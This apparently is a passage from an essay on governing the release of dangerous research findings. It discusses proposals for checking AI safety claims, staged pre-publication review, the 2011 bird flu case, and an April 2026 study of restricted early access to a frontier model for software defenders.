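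*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a way to treat claims whose evidence readers cannot see, a problem the Smyth Report never solved. Authors at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, would list each safety claim and what someone would need in order to check it. If the evidence was too dangerous to publish, a confidential panel could examine it. If the authors would not show it even to the panel, the claim could stay in the paper but would no longer count as strong support. This gives authors a reason to share evidence without forcing them to publish it. Authors might choose whichever tier of disclosure suited them, a risk the proposal acknowledges, so reviewers would have to be able to change it. The same principle would suit findings outside safety research, such as the unnamed problems that OpenAI said its model had solved.

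Atanda and colleagues want review to start before there is anything to publish. Researchers would fill in a short form with their proposal, a longer one within eight weeks of starting the project and no later than its midpoint, and both again at the end. Depending on the risk, they could publish everything, publish the results without the methods, share the results only with people who need them, or not do the research. Early review is sensible because a team can still change its plans, but it would be hard to apply to every result of a fast AI system. The two forms take about an hour and a half together, so completing them once for each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take one person about 27 working weeks. A custodian would have to assess whole batches and reserve the full review for results that looked dangerous.

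Journals cannot enforce a staged release alone, because biologists can post their work on the website bioRxiv before peer review. By the time a journal asks for a dangerous passage to be cut, the full version may have been online for months. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened about 52,000 bioRxiv papers for research that others could misuse. Companies can also publish on their own websites, as OpenAI did.

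Even when experts recommend withholding a finding, people may ignore them. In 2011 researchers made altered bird flu viruses, and an American advisory board at first recommended withholding the mutations. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale, who had served on the board, told the National Academies workshop that the journals, the authors and the National Institutes of Health did not follow this advice. After the controversy, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to give risky papers extra review. The committee has asked authors for changes but has not rejected a paper because of the risk. The lack of rejections could mean that small changes are usually enough, or that the committee is too lenient.

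### Power and delay

Critics of restricted release argue that it gives a few organisations too much power and keeps useful knowledge from people who could build defences. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* accepts both concerns as legitimate but still favours restricted access for some risks, including biological ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* adds that AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond. For a time, a company may therefore be the only body able to decide who gets protection.

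Withholding a method can slow the defenders who need it, and the formula shows when that delay makes waiting the worse choice. In the example, waiting until the safeguard was ready in month 6 gained 36. If immediate publication let engineers everywhere help, and the safeguard was ready in month 2, publishing immediately would also gain 36. It would be the better choice if the engineers finished any sooner. But if the custodian gave the method privately to a group of defenders who also finished in month 2, and published it then, the gain would be 48. Private access is better if the chosen defenders work as fast as the public would, but critics can fairly doubt that a company will choose them well.

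Anthropic tried this approach in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of mostly large American companies so they could search their own and open-source software for flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared these companies with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which could not get the model. Relative to the others, the companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. They repaired reported flaws as quickly as before.

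Before the project, attackers exploited about 1.4 per cent of these companies' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the study is better evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers than it is evidence that attacks became rarer. Anthropic also chose the companies itself, and Mosk could not see whether users had installed the repairs.

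The project had different effects on the defenders it left out. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws to software companies, did not get the model. Those who had worked only on the chosen companies' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They moved to code that the model had not yet searched, which partly made up for the narrow release. Chinese and Russian companies had no access even after Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, and Mosk concludes that the restriction made software security more unequal between countries.

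A custodian can answer part of this criticism by publishing its criteria for early access and letting an outside body apply them. That would not have helped a Chinese hospital software company in 2026, because Anthropic's terms already barred Chinese-controlled companies from using any of its models.
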